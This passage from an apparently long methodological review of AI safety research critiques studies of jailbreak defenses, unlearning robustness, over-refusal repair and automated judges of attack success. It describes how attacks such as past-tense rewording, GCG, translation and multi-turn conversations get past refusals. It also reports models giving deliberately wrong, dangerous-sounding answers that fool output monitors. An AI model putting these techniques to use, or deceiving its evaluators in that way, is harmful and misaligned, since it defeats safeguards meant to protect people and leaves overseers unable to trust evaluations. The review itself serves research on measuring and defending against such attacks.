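| Second-lowest | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| Middle | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.178 |
| Second-highest | 0.135 | 0.358 | 0.270 | 0.207 |
| Highest | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 |

RMU had the best score of the three unlearned models at the lowest learning rate but by far the worst at the next rate up. A team that tested only the lowest rate would have reported that RMU withstood relearning. The highest rate also obscures the differences between the models, because it damaged all of them, including the one that had never trained on the forget set. Scores at that rate are low partly because the models had become worse at everything.

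At the learning rates in the three middle rows, all three unlearned models scored higher than they had before relearning. Forget-Retain Pruning scored lowest of the three at each of those rates, but it still recovered. Changing the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates, could also make a test useless. Two common optimizers restored almost nothing in any model at the learning rate the team used, and a third damaged all the models.

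Longer fine-tuning removed most of the remaining difference. After ten passes through the data at the second-lowest rate, extraction strength reached 0.999 for RMU, 0.820 for NPO and 0.752 for Forget-Retain Pruning. The model that had never trained on the forget set reached 0.365, so some of the increase was new learning, but the unlearned models scored far higher. The pruned model had scored only 0.120 after one pass, so whether it counts as robust depends on how much relearning a developer expects it to face.

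## Jailbreak defenses: what they stopped, what they missed and how failures were used to repair them

An overall attack success rate does not show which attempts a jailbreak defense stopped. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) paired 300 attempts on an undefended model with the same attempts against each of seven safeguards. Without a defense, 74% succeeded. A guard model reduced this to 3%, but five of the other six safeguards made no clear difference. The remaining one reduced it to 65%, with 43 attempts succeeding only without it and 15 only with it. Those 15 may have succeeded because of extra searching, since the attacks on defended models continued from the undefended attempts.

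*Confidently Wrong* (2026) compares the prompt injections that two detectors missed with those they caught. A prompt injection tries to hijack a model with instructions planted in the text it reads. Against models with no other defense, the missed attacks succeeded 39% to 44% of the time and the caught ones 37% to 46%. So the detectors were not just missing attacks that would have failed anyway.

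Developers can repair a defense using the attacks it failed to stop. But a lower attack success rate afterward does not show that analyzing those failures helped, because training on any harmful prompts might have worked as well. The repair may also be too narrow if it is fitted to one version of an attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the most successful version of an attack did not jailbreak every prompt that its other versions could.

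### ASGuard and requests in the past tense

Some models refuse a harmful request in the present tense but answer the same request in the past tense. In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) tried to repair this weakness in four open models. They took 100 harmful requests and generated 20 rewordings of each. They then sampled successful attacks, where the model refused the present-tense version but answered the past-tense one, and failed attacks, where it refused both.

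The team traced circuits for each group with EAP-IG, the method that Cheng and colleagues used to study unlearning. Every MLP block appeared in both groups' circuits, but a few attention heads appeared only in the circuits for successful attacks. The team labeled these heads vulnerable and found 11 among Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads.

ASGuard compares successful attacks with failed ones, and both groups contain past-tense requests, but the groups also differ in the answers used to trace the circuits. For successful attacks, ASGuard paired the past-tense request with a harmful answer and the present-tense request with a refusal, while for failed attacks it paired both with refusals. An attention head found only in the successful group might therefore help produce harmful answers in general, regardless of tense.

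Park and colleagues suggest that the heads detect the past tense and make the request look like a historical question. A probe on the best head identified the tense with 77% accuracy. But a head that only detected tense should also have appeared in the circuits of failed attacks.

Setting the vulnerable heads' outputs to zero lowered attack success by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 1 or 2 points for random heads. The team then replaced this crude intervention with a more precise one:

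H′ = H ⊙ s,

where *H* is a head's output, *s* contains one multiplier for each number in that output, and ⊙ multiplies the two element by element. A multiplier of 1 changes nothing, and 0 removes that number. Training adjusts only the multipliers, 1,408 of them in Llama, to make refusals of the past-tense requests more likely.

In the last step, the team fine-tuned the whole model on refusals with the multipliers in place, then removed the multipliers. The aim was to make the model learn another way to refuse by keeping it from using the vulnerable route during training.

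### What the repair cost

The table compares ASGuard with ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of 30% refusals and 70% normal chat. Each cell lists results for the original model, scaling alone, the full ASGuard procedure and ordinary fine-tuning, in that order. The harmless requests come from OR-Bench-Hard, a set of requests that models often refuse by mistake.

| Model | Past-tense attack success (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | MMLU score |
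|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 / 13 / 8 / 3 | 28.9 / 66.2 / 66.8 / 80.3 | 68.2 / 64.3 / 68.2 / 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51 / 37 / 8 / 0 | 12.9 / 42.6 / 70.5 / 98.5 | 74.2 / 73.1 / 74.0 / 74.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 / 26 / 19 / 0 | 70.5 / 72.4 / 88.0 / 94.9 | 72.2 / 50.3 / 72.2 / 65.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28 / 17 / 9 / 8 | 43.5 / 48.8 / 69.2 / 91.8 | 60.5 / 59.5 / 60.6 / 58.4 |

ASGuard greatly reduced attack success and preserved general knowledge, which scaling alone had badly damaged in Gemma. But it also raised refusals of harmless requests by 17 to 58 points. Only compared with harsher methods, such as this fine-tuning, does it minimize over-refusal as its abstract claims.

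The paper's combined score obscures much of this drawback. On Qwen, ASGuard scored 58.8 and ordinary fine-tuning scored 58.7, although the fine-tuned model refused nearly every harmless request and the researchers call it practically unusable. A competing method, RepBend, reduced Qwen's attack success only to 30%, but it did not increase refusals of harmless requests.

The attack success rates may also be too low, because the team measured them on rewordings of the same 100 requests it had used to find the heads and train the multipliers.

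### Whether the choice of heads mattered

To test whether it mattered which heads were targeted, the team applied the full procedure to ten random heads in Llama that were in neither group's circuits. Attack success fell to 5%, lower than ASGuard's 8%, but refusals of harmless requests rose to 89.0%, compared with 66.8% for ASGuard. Targeting the vulnerable heads therefore wasn't necessary to stop the attacks, though it may have limited the side effects.

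Even that advantage is uncertain. With scaling alone, 25% of attacks succeeded and 43.3% of harmless requests were refused when random heads were used, compared with 13% and 66.2% for the vulnerable heads. Neither result is clearly better. A fairer test would adjust the strength of both versions until they stopped the same share of attacks, then compare how many harmless requests each refused.

A more relevant control would use heads that appear in the circuits of both successful and failed attacks, because a researcher who examined only successful attacks would have selected these heads too. If scaling them worked just as well, the comparison with failed attacks would have added nothing.

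The team tested the repaired Llama on two unfamiliar attacks. The attack success rate fell from 15% to 1% for GCG, which adds a computer-optimized string to the request, and from 30% to 15% for LogiBreak, which rewrites the request in formal logic. Kirch and colleagues tested their probe-guided defense only on plainly worded requests, which is a weaker test.

The transfer also casts doubt on the explanation. The past-tense repair worked almost as well against LogiBreak as a repair built from LogiBreak's own successes and failures, which reduced the rate to 13%. A repair specific to the past-tense heads should not have helped much, because when the researchers repeated their search for LogiBreak, they found two vulnerable heads, neither of which was among the 11 for the past tense. The simplest explanation is that ASGuard made the model more likely to refuse in general, which would also explain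 the harmless requests it refused.

### Why a single-turn defense weakens over several turns

Circuit breakers are a defense that retrains a model to disrupt its own processing of harmful text. The training minimizes

L = max(0, cos(a, a′)),

where *a* is the original model's activation on a harmful response and *a′* is the retrained model's activation on the same text. The loss reaches zero when the two are perpendicular. A separate term keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values.

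Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, studied why this defense fails against attacks spread over a conversation. The defense's developers had reported that unfamiliar single-turn attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. Automated multi-turn attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time. These figures come from different requests and judges, so a better comparison is with the undefended version of the same model, where the multi-turn attacks succeeded 64.2% of the time, only ten percentage points more.

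To look for an internal difference, the team took the final harmful response from each of five successful conversations. They ran it through the model after the whole conversation, after only the last few turns, and after a direct request for the same content. Because the response was identical each time, any change in its activations had to come from the preceding text.

A probe trained on single-turn examples classified most of the response's tokens as harmful when they followed the direct request. As the researchers included more of the conversation, the share classified as harmful usually fell, often sharply with the second turn. With the full conversation included, the activations were closer to those of harmless text. Circuit breakers respond to activations typical of harmful text, so this shift could explain why the conversation did not trigger them.

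The number of turns may not matter in itself. Putting the whole conversation into a single user message gave nearly identical results. Preventing the model from attending to its own earlier replies made the response look more harmful in some conversations but had little effect in others, where the user's messages probably mattered more.

The probe's 99.9% accuracy may be less impressive than it seems. The researchers appear to have split the data by token, so tokens from one response could be in both the training and test sets. They also acknowledge that the probe may detect other differences between single-turn examples and conversations. Placing an unrelated harmless conversation before the same response would help test this.

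Like Ball and colleagues' study, the analysis covers only successful attacks. Nearly half of the automated attempts on the defended model failed, and these could have served as a comparison.

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend training defenses on conversations too. *ShallowDefend* tests this by training several defenses on the same five types of automated multi-turn attack, including X-Boundary, which uses a modified circuit-breaker loss. The table gives the share of safe responses to the attack types used in training, applied to new requests, and to MHJ, a set of attacks written by people. The ShallowDefend rows are for the version trained without a judge.

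| Model | Defense | Safe, familiar attack types | Safe, human-written attacks | Harmless XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 62.5% | 38.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | X-Boundary | 95.0% | 52.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ShallowDefend | 99.5% | 58.5% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 52.5% | 22.3% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | X-Boundary | 71.1% | 27.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | ShallowDefend | 97.6% | 75.2% | 26.4% |

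Training on conversations nearly eliminated failures on familiar attacks in three of the four defended models, but human-written attacks still worked at least a quarter of the time. Testing only the familiar types would have made the problem look almost solved.

### Predicting which models are susceptible

Testing and repairing every model separately is expensive. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tried to reduce this cost by comparing 82 models on the same prompts. They converted each response into a vector that represents its content and calculated the distance between every pair of models:

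D = ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖ ÷ √m,

where *μᵢ* and *μⱼ* contain the two models' average response vectors for each of *m* prompts. They used these distances to place the models on a map, which they call a behavioral geometry. A new model's position on the map then helped predict its attack success rate.

With 50 prompts instead of the full 2,622, the method identified the most susceptible quarter of models with an average precision of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.25. But nearly all of this accuracy came from the new model's own results on the 50 prompts, which the method used along with the map. Adding the map to those results reduced the average error in the predicted success rate by only 0.3 percentage points, compared with about 5 points when the method used five prompts.

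Harmless prompts predicted susceptibility about as well as a typical category of harmful ones. The map therefore seems to capture a model's general way of responding, but it cannot explain why one model is more susceptible than another, since the 82 models differ in data, size and training. Among 100 versions of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their system prompts, attack success ranged from 22% to 80%, so the system prompt alone can make a large difference.

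Helm and colleagues tried to block attacks by placing one example of a refused attack before each prompt. They chose the best of 220 examples for each of 23 models, then gave other models the example chosen for their nearest neighbor on the map. This lowered attack success by 32.7 points, compared with 28.6 points when they used the example chosen for a model from the same provider. The advantage shrank from about 4 points to about 1 when a language model, rather than a search for refusal phrases, judged the responses.

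The defense also caused many unnecessary refusals. Among models using their own best example, compliance with harmless prompts fell from 73% to 41% when measured by the phrase search and from 68% to 47% when measured by the language model. On attacks not used to choose the example, the drop in harmful answers about equaled the rise in refusals of harmless prompts. The examples transferred to new models, but the test attacks came from the same benchmark as those used to choose the examples, so the study does not show that the defense works on new kinds of attack.

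### Learning a reward from its own errors

Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce outputs that earn a high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from the outputs. Many different rewards can explain the same outputs, so the inferred reward is ambiguous. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this ambiguity by focusing on examples that the inferred reward explains badly.

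They began with small language models that they had trained to be less toxic. For each of 20,000 prompts, they paired an output from before this training with one from after it and assumed that the later output had the higher reward. If Δ is the inferred reward of the later output minus that of the earlier one, the standard method minimizes

L = average of max(0, M − Δ),

where *M* is the required margin. With a margin of 0.8, a pair with a difference of 0.5 contributes a loss of 0.3.

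The failure-aware method flags pairs whose reward difference is negative or too small. When toxicity labels are available, it also flags outputs that the inferred reward misclassifies. It then adds a loss with a larger margin for these pairs and learns a separate correction to the reward from them. A "failure" here is an error in the inferred reward, so the flagged pairs need not include any harmful output from the safety-trained model.

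The researchers tested the inferred rewards by using them to train a model with 360 million parameters. About 6% of its outputs were toxic after training with the failure-aware reward, compared with 9% with the standard reward and 4% with the true reward. On 10,000 online comments, the failure-aware reward correctly classified 1,001 that the standard one got wrong, and misclassified 457 that the standard one got right.

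When the method identified failures by their margins, classification improved, but the distance between the recovered reward and the true reward rose from 0.686 to 0.850. This version had the lowest distance according to the paper's text, but not according to its table. Using toxicity labels to identify failures reduced the distance to 0.669, but the standard method did not have those labels.

Patel and colleagues report no comparison with an equal number of random pairs given the same larger margin and separate correction, so the improvement could come from the additional training or the more flexible reward. Their theorem shows that stricter requirements on the failures leave fewer possible rewards, but stricter requirements on random pairs would usually do so too. The stricter requirements could also exclude the true reward, especially if the later output in a difficult pair is not really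 less toxic.

The online comments were unlike the model outputs used to learn the reward, so the study tests transfer to some extent. But it covers only toxicity and does not show whether the method would help with jailbreaks or other safety failures.

### Repairing refusals of harmless requests

Over-refusal, such as declining to explain how to "kill" a computer process, also needs repair. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, argue that it occurs because models process such requests much like harmful ones. They measure the similarity with

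K(x′, x) = ∇z(x′) ∇z(x)ᵀ,

where ∇z describes how the scores for the first token of the response change with the model's weights. If *K* is large, training the model to refuse *x* also makes it more likely to refuse *x′*. In their measurements, the similarity between harmful and harmful-looking requests stayed high throughout safety training.

Before that training, their repair adds a step that separates the middle-layer activations of 500 harmful requests from those of 250 harmless requests that look harmful. The researchers did not distinguish harmless requests that a model had refused from those it had answered, so the step contrasts types of request rather than outcomes.

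One useful control added the same 250 harmless requests to ordinary safety training. The table gives the share of harmless requests answered on XSTest, which supplied those 250 requests, and the average share across four unfamiliar benchmarks. Each cell lists the results for ordinary safety training, the control and contrastive refinement, in that order.

| Model | XSTest answered (%) | Unfamiliar benchmarks answered (%) | Safe responses to harmful requests (%) |
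|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 73 / 75 / 98 | 78 / 78 / 88 | 72 / 77 / 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66 / 74 / 93 | 72 / 78 / 88 | 95 / 95 / 94 |
| Llama-3-8B | 79 / 84 / 93 | 82 / 82 / 92 | 93 / 91 / 91 |

The model trained with contrastive refinement answered about 10 percentage points more of the unfamiliar requests than the control did, with little or no loss of safety. Its training data also included 500 harmful requests that the control's lacked, but these probably don't explain the gain, since more harmful examples would not ordinarily make a model refuse less. The gain therefore seems to come from how the method used the harmless requests.

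The explanation is less well supported than the result. Similarity fell after refinement, but Lu and colleagues measured this on XSTest requests, including some from the set they had trained on. Their proof that separating activations must reduce *K* also has an error. It assumes that the product of two gradients' sizes is no larger than a measure of their overlap, when the product is at least as large.

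Some models lost a little general ability. Llama's accuracy fell from 56% to 51% on difficult science questions and from 45% to 39% on another science test. Qwen2.5-7B improved on the first test but declined on the second. The safety tests were mostly direct harmful requests, so they don't show whether models that had learned to answer harmful-looking questions were also easier to jailbreak.

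## Deciding whether an attack or a defense succeeded

All of these comparisons start with a person or a program labeling the attempts, facts or checkpoints as successes or failures. Later steps rarely catch a wrong label, because researchers build the probes and circuits on the assumption that the labels are correct. In unlearning, the label depends on the strength of the relearning test, and in LOCA it depends on a single token. Researchers have studied labeling errors most closely for jailbreaks, where an automated judge usually supplies the label.

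*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). A comparison can fail the first condition even if the judge makes no errors.

### The best of 392 responses against a single response

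Their main example is a published comparison of GCG, the optimized-string attack, with Generation Exploitation on the chat version of Llama 2 13B. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. Its developers reported a success rate of 89% for their method and 31% for GCG, but they used only one response per request for GCG. For their own method, they sampled 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and had a scoring model pick the most promising one for the judge.

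With that many tries, even an unlikely success becomes almost certain. If each response to a request has probability *p* of being harmful, then *K* independent responses are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability that at least one is harmful is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^K.

If an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding on each response (p = 0.01), the chance that it succeeds at least once in K = 392 responses is P = 1 − (1 − p)^K, or about 98%. The attack's success rate against the same model could be 1% or 98%, depending only on how many responses the researchers sample. A fairer test would also give GCG 392 tries, using strings from different steps of its optimization.

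The formula applies to one request at a time, and requests differ. Suppose *p* is 0.02 for half the requests and 0 for the rest. The average is still 1%, but 392 tries would succeed on only about half the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect when they sampled 49 responses per request at each setting. The share of harmful responses stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (a higher temperature makes word choice more random), but the share of requests with at least one harmful response rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made harmful answers less likely on many requests but raised their probability from almost zero to a small value on others. Over 49 responses, that small probability becomes a much larger chance of at least one harmful answer.

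Repeating a plain request can therefore succeed about as often as using an elaborate jailbreak. The team sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one response as a success. An earlier evaluation of 17 jailbreaks, which allowed about 50 attempts each, had reported 88% for the best one on this model. The two evaluations used different judges, so the five-point difference is little evidence that the jailbreak works better.

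### How judge errors change a success rate

The second condition can fail even when both attacks get the same number of tries. Let *a* be the true attack success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers it flags by mistake. Then

expected reported rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Suppose two systems both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. On the first system, the judge flags 76% of harmful answers and 16% of harmless ones, so the expected share of answers flagged is 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46. On the second, it flags 90% of harmful answers and 30% of harmless ones, so the expected share is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. The second system looks much less safe only because the judge misses fewer of its harmful answers and wrongly flags more of its harmless ones.

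Reversals of this kind occur in published results. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that succeeded on Claude Sonnet more often than on Claude Haiku according to a rule-based judge (40% and 24%), but less often according to a model judge (36% and 64%). They recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each system and attack. Researchers who know those errors can recover the true rate:

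a = (reported rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR).

This gives 0.5 for both systems in the example. However, it corrects only the overall rate, and researchers studying activations also need to know which labels are wrong.

Repeated sampling makes false positives more damaging, because each response is another chance for the judge to err. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon et al., 2026) calculates that a judge with a 1% false positive rate would report success on 39.5% of requests after 50 responses each, and on 98% after 392, even if every response were harmless. This assumes that the errors are independent.

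Even a perfect judge of compliance can't correct for requests that were never harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten "political activities" requests from the evaluation of 17 jailbreaks and found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable.

### One set of attacks, three judges

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (not the group that compared training objectives) ran eight attacks on three open models with 50 harmful requests. They used three judges to decide whether each attack succeeded. Keyword matching counts an attack as successful if the response contains no listed refusal phrase. The other two judges are a trained classifier and a Qwen3 model that follows written instructions for rating how specific and convincing an answer is. The table gives average success rates for four of the attacks.

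| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (repeated rewording) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception (nested science fiction) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks according to two judges and last according to the third. The content of the responses accounts for much of this disagreement. The researchers reviewed the 50 final responses of one model, Vicuna, to translated requests and found that 31 just translated the request back into English, so they contained no refusal phrase but were of no use to an attacker.

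An earlier result on translation had a similar problem. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for sending GPT-4 requests translated into Scots Gaelic, but the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They also had people rate the results of 17 jailbreaks. Keyword matching's ranking of the jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to place less effective jailbreaks higher.

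Nguyen, Menon and colleagues also tested repeated sampling. With one response per request, none of the 50 unmodified requests worked on Llama 2 7B according to any of the judges. With 100 responses per request at an ordinary temperature, the success rate was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the model judge. An informal manual review put it at about 42%. Much of the apparent increase was therefore judge error, but testing only one response per request had still missed a real weakness in the model on a large share of the requests.

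Changing the number of tries also reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna. An attack that rewrites the request beat DeepInception 64% to 32% when it had five separate searches and DeepInception had one response. DeepInception won 66% to 16% when it had five responses and the rewriting attack had one search.

### Judge errors that depend on the attack

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* has no verified labels for individual responses, so it can't establish each judge's error rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides human labels. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models and had people check 6,642 responses that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 of them harmful. (The paper reverses the corresponding percentages, but its distribution of ratings supports the counts.)

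The team then tested four other judges on equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. The HarmBench judge, which Kirch and colleagues used to label their jailbreaks, correctly classified only 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Another judge, JailJudge, ranked a harmful Llama response above a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Combining judges did not solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

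These figures understate judges' accuracy on ordinary data. The sample leaves out plain refusals, which are easy to label, and includes only responses that one judge had already labeled successful jailbreaks. On a broader mix, Souly and colleagues found that the HarmBench judge's scores differed from human ratings by an average of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a mechanism study takes all its successful jailbreaks from responses that a judge flagged, so the narrower sample is more relevant for that group.

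### How wrong labels distort a search for mechanisms

Suppose a feature is active in 80% of the cases where a defense truly failed and 20% of those where it truly succeeded, a gap of 60 percentage points. If 30% of the labeled failures and 10% of the labeled successes are wrong, a researcher would instead observe

labeled failures: 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%

labeled successes: 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%.

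The gap shrinks to 36 points, and the ratio of the two rates falls from 4 to 2.4. This assumes that mislabeled cases have the feature as often as the rest of their true group. Such errors can hide a real mechanism but don't create a false one.

Judging errors are a bigger problem when successful jailbreaks are rare, as they were for most methods in Kirch and colleagues' dataset. Suppose 5% of attempts truly succeed, and the judge flags 90% of these along with 5% of the harmless responses. Slightly more than half of the responses labeled as successful jailbreaks would then be harmless, even though the judge is about 95% accurate overall.

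When a judge's errors vary by attack type, they can lead researchers to infer a mechanism that doesn't exist. Suppose 1,000 translation attempts and 1,000 role-play attempts each produce 100 real jailbreaks. The judge labels every role-play response correctly, but it also flags as jailbreaks 360 translation responses that just repeat the request in English. Translation then looks more effective than role-play, even though both attacks succeeded equally often.

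| | Translation | Role play |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless but flagged | 360 | 0 |
| Labeled harmful | 460 | 100 |
| Labeled harmless | 540 | 900 |

A feature that responds only to foreign-language text would be active in every translation attempt and no role-play attempt. It would be unrelated to the true outcome, because translations make up half of the truly harmful responses and half of the truly harmless ones. But it would be active in 82% of the responses labeled harmful (460 of 560) and 38% of those labeled harmless (540 of 1,440). This false gap of about 45 points is larger than the 36-point gap observed for the real mechanism.

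If a judge mistakenly counts translating the request back as a jailbreak, a probe trained on several jailbreak methods is more likely to learn to recognize the method. An intervention might not reveal the mistake. If removing the feature made the model refuse instead of translating the request back, the same judge would report fewer jailbreaks, which would seem to confirm the mechanism.

### Answers that look harmful but are of little use

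A judge may also correctly decide that the model complied, even though the answer is too vague or wrong to help anyone. Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, use such answers to train a defense. They had an uncensored model write replies that would look harmful to an automated judge but would not work. For example, one reply to a malware request begins by telling the user to tap the Ctrl keys three times.

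| Measure | Harmful answers | Honeypot answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by a panel of judges | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| Rated actionable by a judge told to look for usable detail | 78.2% | 36.1% |
| Average human rating of actionability (0–4) | 3.38 | 1.50 |

The training penalizes both kinds of answer, but it also teaches the model to prefer the honeypot if it fails to refuse. The preference part of the loss is

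L = −log σ(β[s(honeypot) − s(harmful) − m]),

where *s* is the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, *m* is the margin by which the honeypot should be likelier, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. Simko and colleagues added honeypots to two defenses: circuit breakers and a threshold defense that directly lowers the probability of harmful text. They tested two models under two kinds of attack. One kind optimizes the numerical representation of the input, and the other is an adaptive attacker that learns from its earlier attempts.

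Averaged over four judges, attack success was lower with honeypots in seven of the eight settings. In the eighth, circuit breakers on Llama-3 8B under the adaptive attacker, it rose from 47.4% to 54.6%. The judges often disagreed. Each cell in the next table gives attack success without honeypots, then with them.

| Setting | HarmBench judge | WildGuard judge | Actionability judge |
|---|---|---|---|
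| Llama, threshold, adaptive attacker | 75.1 → 54.6% | 96.6 → 92.7% | 58.1 → 32.2% |
| Llama, circuit breakers, adaptive attacker | 38.1 → 46.8% | 98.0 → 95.6% | 12.7 → 20.0% |
| Qwen, circuit breakers, adaptive attacker | 65.4 → 53.2% | 97.1 → 93.7% | 44.4 → 8.3% |
| Qwen, circuit breakers, optimized input | 50.0 → 14.6% | 73.2 → 95.1% | 6.1 → 2.4% |

The change in the last row is a large improvement according to one standard judge and a large setback according to another. Measures also conflicted in an ablation. The strongest preference for honeypots raised HarmBench's attack success rate from 58% to 66%, but the ratio of actionable answers to flagged ones fell from 58% to 43%, so actionable answers fell from about 34% to 29% of all attempts.

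The actionability judge was instructed to reject honeypots, which could favor the method, so the human ratings matter. Under the adaptive attacker on Qwen, honeypots lowered average actionability from 2.43 to 1.71 for the threshold defense and from 1.95 to 0.84 for circuit breakers. But with circuit breakers, refusals also rose from 25% to 57% of responses, which accounts for most of that drop if refusals scored zero. With the threshold defense, refusals rose only from 29% to 34%, so most of the drop came from less useful answers, which is what the training was meant to produce.

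Useless answers can also arise without such training. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that some models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but are deliberately wrong. These answers fooled every output-based monitor tested, but linear probes on the activations detected them reliably. A group labeled "successful jailbreaks" may therefore mix two internal processes, and an average over the group may not describe either one.

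### Grades and probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels

One alternative is to grade each answer. Souly and colleagues' StrongREJECT score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2,

where *refused* is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A fully specific but only half-convincing answer scores 0.75, and a refusal scores 0. Grading separates weak answers from strong ones, but only if the judge can recognize a useful answer. The honeypot about the Ctrl keys scored 0.91, almost as high as the 0.98 for a usable answer to the same request.

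Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoid this problem with questions that have known answers. They made models refuse mathematics or biology questions, jailbroke them, and checked whether the answers were correct. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ original accuracy.

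The jailbreak tax is the proportion of a model's accuracy that is lost when a jailbreak is used, so a fall from 90% to 45% is a tax of 50%. Jailbreaks with similar success rates had very different taxes. Filling the prompt with example dialogues reduced accuracy only slightly, while attacks that rewrite the request reduced it by as much as 92% in mathematics. The method gives an objective grade, but most of the refusals it was tested on came from instructions or training that the researchers had added, so they may not work like a model's ordinary safety behavior.

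The other alternative is to estimate how often a model refuses each request. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models, with 20 responses per request across four temperatures. A judge labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the label of a single response matched the overall label 92.5% of the time, from 98.7% at temperature 0 to 90.3% at temperature 1. Judge errors caused some of the changes, including those for at least 9 of the 81 requests whose labels changed at temperature 0 on one model.

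Copyright requests were by far the least stable and had the highest rate of full compliance, 45.9%. Comparing answered requests with refused ones could therefore amount to comparing copyright requests with requests on other topics.

Probabilities are especially useful for studies that predict the outcome from the prompt, as Kirch and colleagues' probes do. The activations at the end of a prompt are essentially the same each time the model processes it, even if the sampled responses differ. If a model answers a request half the time, no probe on those activations can predict any one response better than chance. A probe could still predict the 50% rate, so researchers could train it on that rate instead of a single yes-or-no label.

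Estimating the rate takes many responses, especially when failures are rare. If a request has a 1% chance of a harmful answer, 20 responses will all be harmless 82% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues suggest plotting the share of requests with at least one harmful answer against the number of responses, which would distinguish a model that almost never fails from one that fails only after many tries. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* similarly recommends that, when an attack has several versions, researchers report how typical the best version's success rate is and how many additional prompts the other versions can jailbreak.

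## Designing a comparison of successes and failures

Once researchers trust their labels, they can carry out a success-versus-failure comparison in six steps:

1. Fix the unit of comparison and the outcome, including the judge and the number of responses per prompt.
2. Choose the comparison group.
3. Match the two groups on anything else that could explain the outcome, or record it and adjust for it later.
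4. Search part of the data for a difference between the groups.
5. Use that difference to predict the outcomes of new cases.
6. Intervene on the difference to see whether the outcome changes.

Researchers first have to define success, before anyone looks at the activations. Otherwise, they may settle on whichever definition gives the clearest difference between successes and failures.

### Choosing cases by their outcome

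Epidemiologists have long worked with samples chosen by outcome. In a case-control study, they select people with a disease (the cases) and people without it (the controls), then compare how often each group had some earlier exposure. Vandenbroucke, von Elm and colleagues (2007) explain in *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* that the controls should represent the population that produced the cases.

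In a study of why some jailbreaks work, the cases are successful attempts. Suitable controls are failed attempts on the same model, from the same mix of requests and attack methods. Plain harmful requests are worse controls because they differ from every jailbreak, including the ones that failed.

The researcher decides how many failures to include, so the sample can't show how common success is. It can still provide an odds ratio. Suppose 40 of 1,000 attempts succeed, and a feature is active in 30 of the 40 successes and 240 of the 960 failures:

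odds ratio = (30 ÷ 10) ÷ (240 ÷ 720) = 9.

If the researcher keeps all 40 successes but only 40 randomly chosen failures, the feature should be active in about 10 of those failures. The odds ratio is then (30 ÷ 10) ÷ (10 ÷ 30), which is still 9. But 75% of the sampled attempts with the feature succeed (30 of 40), compared with 11% in the full data (30 of 270).

Sampling the failures saves work when the internal analysis is slow, as with circuit tracing. Sampling more failures per success makes the estimate more precise, but with diminishing returns. With *k* failures per success, the variance is roughly proportional to 1 + 1/k, so going from one to four lowers this factor from 2 to 1.25, and adding more can't lower it below 1.

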